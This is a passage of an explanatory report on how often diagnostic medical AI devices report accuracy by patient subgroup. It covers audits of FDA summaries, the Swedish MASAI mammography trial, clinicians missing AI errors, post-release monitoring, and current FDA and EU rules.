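STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published consensus recommendations on these problems in 2024. The project asks people who create datasets to describe who is in the data and who is missing, how they collected the data and assigned the labels, and any known biases or limitations. It asks people who use datasets to develop or test AI to identify groups at risk of worse results, compare performance across those groups and report the limits of their data.

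Such documentation would help separate the causes of a gap. A description of how patients entered a dataset can reveal uneven sampling, and a description of the labelling can show whether a doctor, software or a later CT scan supplied the diagnosis. Documentation can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, so someone still has to look at the images to find one.

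## What studies and manufacturers report about subgroups

Hospitals choosing a diagnostic AI can rarely examine the test data, so they depend on what researchers and manufacturers publish. The table shows the three things an author can report about a subgroup, using a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| What the author reports | Example |
|---|---|
| Who was in the test set | 480 of the 1,000 patients were women |
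| Accuracy in each group | The AI found 46 of 50 cases in women (92%) and 42 of 50 in men (84%) |
| Whether the groups differ | Sensitivity was 8 points higher in women (95% confidence interval −5 to 21) |

The number of women in the test set shows that the researchers could have measured accuracy in women, but not how accurate the tool was for them. Readers need the accuracy figures to judge that. The comparison with men shows that the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The make-up of the test set still matters because it shows how many patients each percentage is based on.

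Several research teams have audited what authors and manufacturers report. Some counted how often reports described the test patients, and others counted how often they gave accuracy by group, so similar percentages can mean different things.

### Published studies

Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 (72%) reported the number of patients by sex, age or race, and 83 (15%) reported the AI's accuracy in each group. Only 77 studies reported both, and they covered 52 of the 252 products.

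| Characteristic | Studies giving group sizes | Studies giving accuracy by group | Studies giving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |

Few studies reported the number of patients in each age band, and an average age does not show how many patients were over 80. Another 27 studies reported accuracy by age band without these numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether a sensitivity of 100% in the oldest band is based on three patients or 300.

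The 77 studies that gave both vary widely in size. The supplement by Walston and colleagues lists the Dhaka tuberculosis study, with 23,954 people, and an abdominal MRI study with eight. At least eight of the 77 had fewer than 100 patients. The review did not count how many authors tested whether the groups differed.

The evidence is concentrated on a few products and types of image. Lunit's chest X-ray product had 34 studies, 16 of which gave accuracy by group, while 135 products had only one study of any kind. Accuracy by group appeared in 30% of chest X-ray studies, 10% of CT studies and 7% of ultrasound studies. A hospital buying ultrasound software is therefore unlikely to find published results for its older or heavier patients.

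Walston and colleagues conclude that authors have not become more likely to report accuracy by group, but their data can't rule out a substantial improvement. The odds of such reporting rose by an estimated factor of 1.039 a year, with a confidence interval of 0.959 to 1.127. Over ten years, this interval allows anything from a fall of a third to a threefold rise in the odds.

### What manufacturers disclose

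When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device, it publishes a summary of the supporting evidence. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found accuracy figures for separate patient groups for 60 devices (8.7%), including figures by sex for 49, by age for 37 and by race or ethnicity for 17. The share was 2.5% among devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% among later ones.

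Fewer than half of these summaries gave a sample size for their tests. The median among those that did was 300, which is too few to measure sensitivity precisely in most subgroups.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Among the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, they found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% and on age subgroups for 23.2%. As shares of all 903 devices, these are 16% and 13%. The first two percentages make reporting appear much better because they leave out devices with no reported clinical study.

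Windecker and colleagues probably also counted a different kind of information. They describe looking for baseline demographics in these subgroups, which suggests that they counted descriptions of patients rather than accuracy results. Only 183 of the 505 devices had any published sensitivity. If all 145 devices with information on sex had reported sensitivity separately for men and women, four-fifths of the devices with a sensitivity figure would have broken it down by sex. That would be surprising, because Lin and colleagues found accuracy by sex for only 49 of 691 devices.

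Descriptions of test patients seem to have become more common. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 43.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 included patients' sex, and 15.5% included race or ethnicity. They compare this with a 2024 review of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023, in which only 3.6% of summaries included race or ethnicity. Because the earlier review pooled almost three decades, some of the improvement may have come before 2024. These percentages don't measure how accurate the devices were in any group.

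Manufacturers in Japan disclose even less in their package inserts. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the inserts of all 20 approved AI products for radiology. None gave accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity. Sixteen gave only the number of cases, with no description of the patients. A product for detecting rib fractures had a test set of 64 images, half of them abnormal.

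Three of the Japanese inserts gave accuracy by scanner manufacturer. One product for lung nodules, for example, had a sensitivity of 69% on Siemens and Canon scanners, 67% on Philips and 65% on GE. A company that can report results by scanner could also report them for patients over 75, if it knows their ages.

### The same devices in two kinds of document

Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, identified 24 AI devices for these conditions, most of which measure the volume of brain structures on MRI. For each device, they checked both the FDA's summaries and peer-reviewed papers. The summaries described validation data for two devices (8.3%), and the papers did so for ten (41.7%).

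Most of the papers also gave the patients' age and sex, but fewer than half of the summaries did. Neither kind of document gave race or ethnicity for more than one device. Carey reports in *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* that the team found no information about training or validation data in either place for 12 of the 24 devices. These tools are meant mainly for older people, so one would expect manufacturers at least to describe the ages of the people they tested.

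Eight of these devices had validation data in a journal but not in their FDA summaries, so an audit of the summaries alone would have wrongly concluded that they had none. This audit, too, counted descriptions of the data and did not measure accuracy by group.

### Registered trials and the patients they exclude

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials, the strongest kind of evidence, and found them for only 34 of the 1,357 authorised AI devices (2.5%). They describe these trials as prospective, although their table lists four as retrospective. Nine of the 34 included any subgroup analysis: five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity, with some covering more than one.

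Almost all the trials excluded children. They often excluded pregnant patients, people who did not speak English, and people with what the paper calls "mental impairment", particularly in neurology. A neurology tool may be used on many people with dementia, and a trial that excludes them gives no evidence of how well the tool works for them.

Some of the percentages are based on very few trials. Five of 12 cardiovascular trials (42%) excluded pregnant patients, as did one of three radiology trials (33%), but one trial is too few to show whether the practice is common in radiology.

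Excluding children from validation is reasonable if the device is only for adults, but its label may not make this clear. Nearly 60% of the FDA's statements of intended use give no patient age, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026). Evidence can also be missing for devices meant for children. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) found 149 devices authorised for children, but the patients' ages in the validation data were available for only 54.

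### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Documents | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 papers on radiology products | Accuracy by sex, age or race, with group sizes | 77 (14%) |
| Lin and colleagues | FDA summaries of 691 devices | Accuracy by patient group | 60 (8.7%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | FDA information on 505 devices with a clinical study | Information on sex subgroups, probably descriptions only | 145 (28.7%) |
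| Almarie and colleagues | FDA summaries of 168 devices | Sex of the patients | 73 (43.5%) |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | Accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity | 0 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials | Any subgroup analysis | 9 (26%) |

The two highest percentages probably measure only the reporting of who was tested. Where researchers clearly counted the papers or FDA summaries that reported accuracy by group, the share was 14% or less.

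Dividing the nine trials with a subgroup analysis by all 1,357 devices gives 0.7%, the share of devices with a subgroup analysis in a registered trial linked to their authorisation. The share with any subgroup results is higher. Lin and colleagues had already found such results in the summaries of 60 devices, and most of the papers in the Walston review would not have counted as registered trials.

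Searching both papers and summaries is the best way for a hospital to find out whether a product's accuracy in older patients has been published. None of the six audits in the table combined these two sources for a large set of devices, so the share of products with a public subgroup result is unknown.

### What a missing figure means

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out manufacturers' internal studies, which may include unpublished analyses by age, as well as published studies that nobody registered. They also could not open every FDA summary in full. Walston and colleagues had trouble finding papers because standard index terms do not separate commercial products from research software, and a single author did the search.

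Missing information could still signal a higher risk of recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that among 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. In Windecker and colleagues' figures, 30% of recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. Hardware problems could explain part of this raw difference, because two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and some recalls in Lin and colleagues' audit were for faults such as a weak battery. Neither result is specifically about missing subgroup figures.

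A buyer can ask the vendor whether it has a subgroup analysis and, if the analysis is unpublished, whether it will share it. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez suggests asking for the trial's registration number and main outcome, whether the test patients resemble the hospital's own, and who was excluded. It would also help to ask, for each group that matters to the hospital, how many patients with the disease the AI flagged and how many it missed, and how many patients without the disease it flagged and how many it cleared. With these four counts, the hospital can calculate sensitivity, specificity and their confidence intervals for each group.

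### Body size and case complexity

Most audits cover only age, sex and race. The data sheet that Walston and colleagues used, for example, has no column for body size or disease severity. Abulibdeh and colleagues recorded whether trials excluded obese patients, but listed no trial that analysed its results by weight.

Unlike the others, Lin and colleagues looked for results on any kind of patient group. In the device summaries, they found accuracy by body mass index for five of the 691 devices (less than 1%), by diabetes for one and by skin tone for one. Results by body mass index were this rare even though it can affect far more tools than skin tone can.

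No audit here gives a figure for case complexity, so we don't know how often manufacturers test their tools separately on complex cases. If a manufacturer published specificity for X-rays with one finding and with four, as the Danish researchers did, the result would not fit any category these teams report. Lin and colleagues might have recorded it under other factors, but they were looking for assessments of bias and may not have counted a breakdown by number of findings as one. An auditor could find out how often manufacturers run such tests by adding two columns to the data sheet, one for severity and one for the number of findings or other illnesses.

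### A proposed ladder of evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that evidence should build up in three phases, as it does for drugs.

| Phase | Study | Minimum size | What it must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before clearance | Retrospective test on diverse data | None given | A description of the patients |
| 1, around clearance | Prospective study in normal clinical work | 500 patients | Safety and usability measures chosen in advance |
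| 2, after clearance | Trial at several centres | 2,000 patients | Outcomes such as death or readmission, and subgroup analyses chosen in advance |

The subgroups would cover sex, age, race, language, other illnesses and location. Including other illnesses improves on the usual list because it would bring in some of the complex patients the audits miss.

Subgroup analysis becomes compulsory only in the last phase, when doctors are already using the device. Phase 0 requires manufacturers to describe their test patients but not to report accuracy in each group. Requiring those results in phase 0 would warn doctors earlier and would cost manufacturers little, because a company that has recorded every patient's age and sex needs no new data to calculate sensitivity in women over 75.

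The minimum sizes are also too small for many subgroup questions. If 10% of 500 patients have the disease, phase 1 would include about 25 men and 25 women who have it. Detecting 23 of the 25 cases in women would give a sensitivity of 92%, with a confidence interval of 75% to 98%. The 2,000 patients in phase 2 would include about 100 cases in each sex, fewer than the 140 needed to detect a gap between 95% and 85%. Abulibdeh and colleagues chose 500 partly because 73.5% of current trials enroll fewer patients. That makes 500 an improvement on current practice but does not show that it is enough.

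Trials of this size also take time, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that a company may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends. That is a reason to repeat the cheaper retrospective tests, including the subgroup analyses, after each update.

### What the guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what authors should include in a paper. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers studies that build or test prediction models. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide, explains that both keep the core of older checklists and add recommendations on matters such as data sources, external evaluation and fairness.

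TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting performance in key subgroups as well as overall. The older STARD 2015 checklist includes items on how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other diagnoses were present in those who did not. Readers need both to judge whether a study used clear-cut cases and unusually healthy controls.

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI for a different purpose, to judge other people's studies. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes how the tool examines a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis to assess the risk of bias and whether the results apply to the intended patients. A study that describes its patients fully could still be rated poorly because it recruited only obvious cases.

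FUTURE-AI is a broader consensus guideline on building and deploying trustworthy AI in healthcare, and fairness between groups is one of its principles. Walston and colleagues recommend it for validation studies, along with the TRIPOD and PROBAST tools. For hospitals whose records lack age, sex or race, they suggest running the product on a second, well-documented dataset and reporting accuracy by group there. This could reveal a weakness in the product, though the result would not describe the hospital's own patients.

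### Do guidelines change what authors report?

The best available evidence concerns the older STARD checklist and is not specific to AI. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 articles that the journal *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, after the journal had made STARD compulsory. The share of authors who explained whether they had recruited patients consecutively, at random or by convenience rose from 56% to 93%, and the share who stated their objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%. Reporting of other items, such as where and when the researchers found their patients, hardly changed (56% and 63%).

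The rise in reporting of recruitment is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it does not prove that the rule caused it. There is no comparison group, and reporting may have been improving in other journals too.

Large gaps in reporting can remain long after a checklist is published. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examines 114 articles from *European Radiology*, also from 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% reported how unclear results were handled or how the sample size was chosen. Equally few included a table of test results against the reference standard, which readers need to recalculate sensitivity and specificity. Authors who omit that table for their full set of patients are unlikely to provide one for each age group.

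It is too early to say whether the AI versions will do better. The Walston review ended in November 2024, before STARD-AI appeared and only months after TRIPOD+AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors and that the guideline's effect will depend on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

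Regulators may have more influence than journals, because a company needs authorisation to sell its product but does not need to publish a paper. Lin and colleagues found that the share of FDA summaries reporting accuracy by patient group rose from 2.5% to 19.3% after the agency recommended greater transparency and monitoring for bias in 2021. The kinds of device reaching the market also changed over that period, so the recommendations may not explain the whole rise.

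## What it takes to call a diagnostic AI safe for a group of patients

A safety claim is a statement that a device's risks are acceptable for a stated use in stated patients. An example is the claim that a chest X-ray tool is acceptable as an aid to radiologists who read films of people over 80. Getting from "accurate in a study" to a claim like that takes six premises:

1. Researchers measured the tool's accuracy soundly.
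2. The study patients match the patients on whom doctors will use the tool.
3. No important group falls far below the average, or the label excludes any group that does.
4. The remaining errors are acceptable compared with the care these patients get now.
5. A clinician catches enough of the errors.
6. All this stays true after release.

If someone is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 53% sure that all six are true (0.9⁶). But evidence for one premise can sometimes replace evidence for another. If a trial compares outcomes for people over 80 with and without the tool, nobody has to estimate separately how many of the tool's errors doctors catch, because the errors they miss already affect the trial's result.

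Most accuracy studies address only premises 1 to 3, and each often fails. The reference standard can be poor, as in 25 of the 44 CT fracture studies. A study can compare obvious cases with unusually healthy controls. And a tool with an overall sensitivity of 84% could miss every case in a group that makes up a tenth of the people with the disease.

### What the label covers

A product's intended-use statement determines which patients the safety claim covers. It usually names the condition, the kind of image, the user and the tool's role, and sometimes the patients' ages. A statement such as "Helps radiologists detect pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults" applies to a 90-year-old lying on a trolley as well as a 30-year-old standing up. If the manufacturer limits the statement to X-rays taken standing, the claim no longer requires evidence about patients too frail to stand.

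The evidence needed to call a tool safe depends as much on the tool's role as on the patients. A program might mark possible cancers on mammograms that two radiologists would read anyway, or it might be used to choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two. The program's own sensitivity is the same in both uses, but the second needs stronger evidence because a mammogram showing cancer could get a low score and therefore have one reader instead of two.

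Narrowing the label makes a claim easier to support but doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Many hospitals automatically send every chest X-ray to the software, so it will also score patients the label excludes, and the doctor may never have read the label. An exclusion works better if the software checks the patient's age and withholds its result for patients the label excludes. Those patients then get the same care as before, so they lose out if the tool would have helped them.

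### Worse for one group but better than its present care

Whether a tool would help older patients depends on how well doctors diagnose them now. In this invented example, 80% of the people with the disease are under 75.

| Sensitivity | Under 75 | 75 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present care | 85% | 65% | 81% |
| Tool A | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Tool B | 95% | 60% | 88% |

Tool A's sensitivity is ten points lower in older patients than in younger ones, but among older patients it finds 15 more of every 100 cases than doctors find now. A rule against any tool with a ten-point gap would withhold Tool A from the people who gain most. Tool B has the same overall sensitivity but would harm older patients, because it would miss five more of every 100 cases among them than doctors miss now. Telling a helpful tool from a harmful one requires the top row of the table, broken down by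 age, because neither overall sensitivity nor the gap between age groups is enough.

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average, so it can rise even when sensitivity for one group falls sharply. If that group makes up 20% of the people with the disease and sensitivity for everyone else rises by ten points, overall sensitivity rises unless the group's sensitivity falls by 40 points or more.

Few studies measure how well current care performs in each age group. The Dhaka tuberculosis study did, and found that radiologists correctly cleared only 47.9% of people aged 60 or over who didn't have the disease. A tool with a specificity of 55% in that group would probably look worse than it does in younger people. But if it matched the radiologists' sensitivity, it would still give about seven fewer false alarms than they do for every 100 older people without tuberculosis.

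The studies of older patients found that specificity fell more often than sensitivity did, so the decision often depends on what a false alarm leads to. Suppose a tool raises sensitivity from 65% to 80% but lowers specificity from 85% to 70%. Among 1,000 older patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it finds 15 more cases and causes 135 more false alarms, or nine for each extra case. That is probably worthwhile if the next step is a sputum test, but it may not be if the next step is a lung biopsy, which can cause a collapsed lung in someone already frail.

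### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on how a tool compares with current care comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

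The researchers followed the women for at least two years to count interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. The table's figure for invasive cancers comes from AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), and its figure for extremely dense breasts comes from Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026).

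| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity, invasive cancers | 78.3% | 70.9% |
| Sensitivity, extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers. The limit, set in advance, was a 20% increase. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed narrowly, because the top of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20. The apparent fall of 12% could be due to chance.

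Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding additional cancers, and much less of it from catching cancers that would have surfaced before the next screening. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the control radiologists had found 76 more slow-growing cancers and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, their sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

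Some of the additional cancers would have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may allow gentler treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to cause harm. The trial covered one screening round and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

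Gommers and colleagues describe the gain in sensitivity as consistent across age and breast density. As with Tool A, screening with AI was less sensitive in women with extremely dense breasts than in women overall (71.1% against 80.5%), but more sensitive than current care was for them (60.0%). The size of that gain is uncertain. If we assume that a tenth of the cancers in each group were in women with extremely dense breasts, the confidence interval for the 11-point difference would run from about −10 to +32 points.

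Interval cancers are even harder to compare by subgroup. In a subgroup containing a quarter of the women, with the same ratio of 0.88, the confidence interval would run from about 0.48 to 1.6, so it would not rule out 60% more interval cancers with AI.

The women were aged 40 to 74, with three-quarters under 64, so the trial provides no evidence about women of 80. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, according to AJMC. One inexperienced radiologist reading alone with AI would be a different form of care from the one tested. The trial used a single make of mammography machine and recorded no data on race or ethnicity.

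Women whose cancers get a low score are the most likely to be worse off, because one radiologist now reads their mammograms instead of two. In a small study of 46 interval cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI had scored 19 (41%) as low risk. Radiologists who looked back at those 19 saw no sign of cancer in 12, but the other seven showed at least a faint sign that a second reader might have noticed. In the Swedish trial, interval cancers did not increase, so any such harm was evidently offset on average.

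Women with extremely dense breasts could get better care than a mammogram read by two radiologists. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites a Dutch trial in which an invitation to an MRI scan halved the rate of interval cancers. For these women, mammography with AI could improve on present care and still be a poor choice where MRI is available.

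### Do doctors catch the errors?

Manufacturers often describe their product as an aid and leave the decision to a doctor. The safety claim then depends on how often the doctor overrules the tool when it is wrong. Most of the evidence of harm reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) comes from small experiments or studies with weak designs.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real products are wrong less often, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the drop in a clinic could be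 much smaller.

In a second experiment, ten readers from the British screening programme each read 60 examinations with and without an AI. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it.

That difference matters for any safety claim that relies on a doctor to catch what the AI misses. Suppose an AI finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the doctor accepts all 80. A manufacturer who assumes that doctors will find 71% of the other 20, as they do unaided, would expect the pair to miss six cancers. If doctors find only 39%, the pair misses 12. In a group where the AI finds only 60 of 100, the pair would miss 24 cancers instead of the expected 12. The gap between expected and actual misses is therefore largest in the group where the AI is weakest. The experiment was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would,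 so these numbers are only an illustration.

A doctor can inspect the mark that comes with a false alarm, but has no particular place to look when the AI misses a cancer. Sánchez suggests, as a hypothesis, that AI assistance works best where its output is easy to check, as with a marked spot on a mammogram. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. The hypothesis would explain why complex cases are a particular problem. On a chest X-ray with four findings, a doctor can inspect a marked patch in a second, but may need an earlier film and the patient's history to decide whether it is pneumonia, fluid or an old scar.

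Doctors also fail to take good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have advanced several generations since GPT-4, and stronger ones could help doctors more, but their errors may also be harder to catch. Microsoft's system got 83% of the puzzle cases right and physicians with reference books got 36%, so physicians would have trouble recognising when the system was wrong.

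Training alone does not stop wrong AI advice from misleading physicians. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

Regular use of AI may also make doctors worse at catching its errors. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that marks polyps. The share of examinations in which experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Differences in patients or season could explain some of this drop, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts. If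 it does, a study done before doctors grew used to a tool would overestimate how many of its errors they will catch later.

Given these results, a manufacturer should measure the errors that remain after the doctor has seen the AI's output, separately for older and complicated patients, rather than assume that the doctor will correct them. Doctors and AI can still work well together, as in the Swedish trial, where radiologists using AI found more cancers with no more false positives.

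### Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can permanently establish a model's accuracy, because patient populations and measurements vary between places and change over time.

Hospitals that use the same admission criteria can still have different mixes of patients. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The models tested had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

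The clearest example of the risk from measurement is an AI that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on traits such as age and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The AI had apparently learned much more about how hospitals handle people with suspected fractures than about the bones. Such a tool could lose most of its accuracy when a hospital replaces its scanner.

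A model's probabilities can become less accurate over time even if it still ranks patients by risk as well as before. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, was tested in a study that ran from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, showed no steady decline. EuroSCORE is a prognostic model, but a diagnostic AI's probabilities can also become too high if the disease becomes rarer.

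Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital test a model locally before using it and consider monitoring it afterwards. They cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category, usually the people with the disease. A hypothetical hospital that sees 50 people with pneumonia a month, five of them over 80, could collect that many cases in two to four months. For the over-80s alone, it would need 20 to 40 months, unless it used stored X-rays from earlier years.

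A drop in sensitivity in one group can take months to detect by monitoring that group, and years by monitoring only the average. Suppose that the AI's sensitivity at this hospital is 90% in all age groups, and that after an update it drops to 75% in people over 80 but doesn't change in younger patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the hospital needs about 33 cases in people over 80, which takes about seven months. Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 88.5%, and detecting that would take about 2,600 cases, or more than four years. If 20 such hospitals sent their counts by age to the manufacturer, it would have the 33 cases in ten days.

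These calculations assume that the hospital learns who actually had pneumonia, which is harder once doctors use the tool. If doctors tend to agree with its misses, their reports will record those patients as healthy. In the earlier example, the AI finds 80 of 100 cancers and doctors find eight of the other 20. The doctors' reports would then show only 88 cancers, so the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 91% instead of 80%. A reliable check needs a source that the tool has not influenced, such as later scans, a cancer registry, or a sample of images that radiologists read without seeing the AI's output.

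A hospital can meanwhile track the share of patients the tool flags in each age group, which requires no diagnoses. This is how the British mammography team found within about two weeks that its threshold was too low. These rates can't measure missed disease, but a sudden change in one group is a reason to look at the images.

A bad tool can stay in use for a long time if no one deliberately checks it. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw too few alerts at a time to tell how often the model was wrong.

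### What regulators require now

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit, is the most detailed official text in the United States. It recommends external validation and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent the intended patients, including disease severity, other illnesses, height and weight where available. These characteristics go beyond the age, sex and race that most audits count, and cover much of what makes a case complex.

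The draft also calls for results by subgroup, generally including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment. It warns that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and narrow its intended use. For image-reading aids, it describes studies that compare doctors with and without the tool as the usual main test, so the evaluation does not assume that doctors will correct the tool's errors.

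A manufacturer needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" in each group are enough. This makes sense for rare groups, but it also lets a company whose label covers "adults" sell its tool for use in people over 80 with far less evidence than the large study it would need to advertise the tool as accurate in that age group.

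The draft describes what a monitoring plan might track, including changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence and user behaviour. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a pneumonia missed in a very ill 85-year-old is unlikely to reach the agency that way because it may not be recognised as the software's error.

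None of these recommendations is binding. The FDA's website still labelled the document a draft in July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists the final version on its "B-list", which is guidance to be published "as resources permit". FDA's related *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. It covers plans under which a company can have certain software updates authorised in advance.

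On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images and would include a language model that suggests diagnoses. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's model would have to evaluate the finished device. The paper changes no rules, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October.

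The European Union's approach is more binding, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the AI Act because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 10 of the Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups on whom the system will be used. The article sets no minimum number of patients per group and no limit on the gap between groups. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

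### What should come before approval?

People who accept all six premises can still disagree about which of them a manufacturer must establish before selling a tool.

Some would require results for every important group before a tool is released. They stress the premise that no group falls far below the average, and they have a strong case, because evidence shows that after release doctors miss many of the tool's errors and a failure in a small group barely changes the overall figures. The analysis takes little extra work, since the manufacturer already has the test data, and the manufacturer has less reason to look for bad news once the product is on sale.

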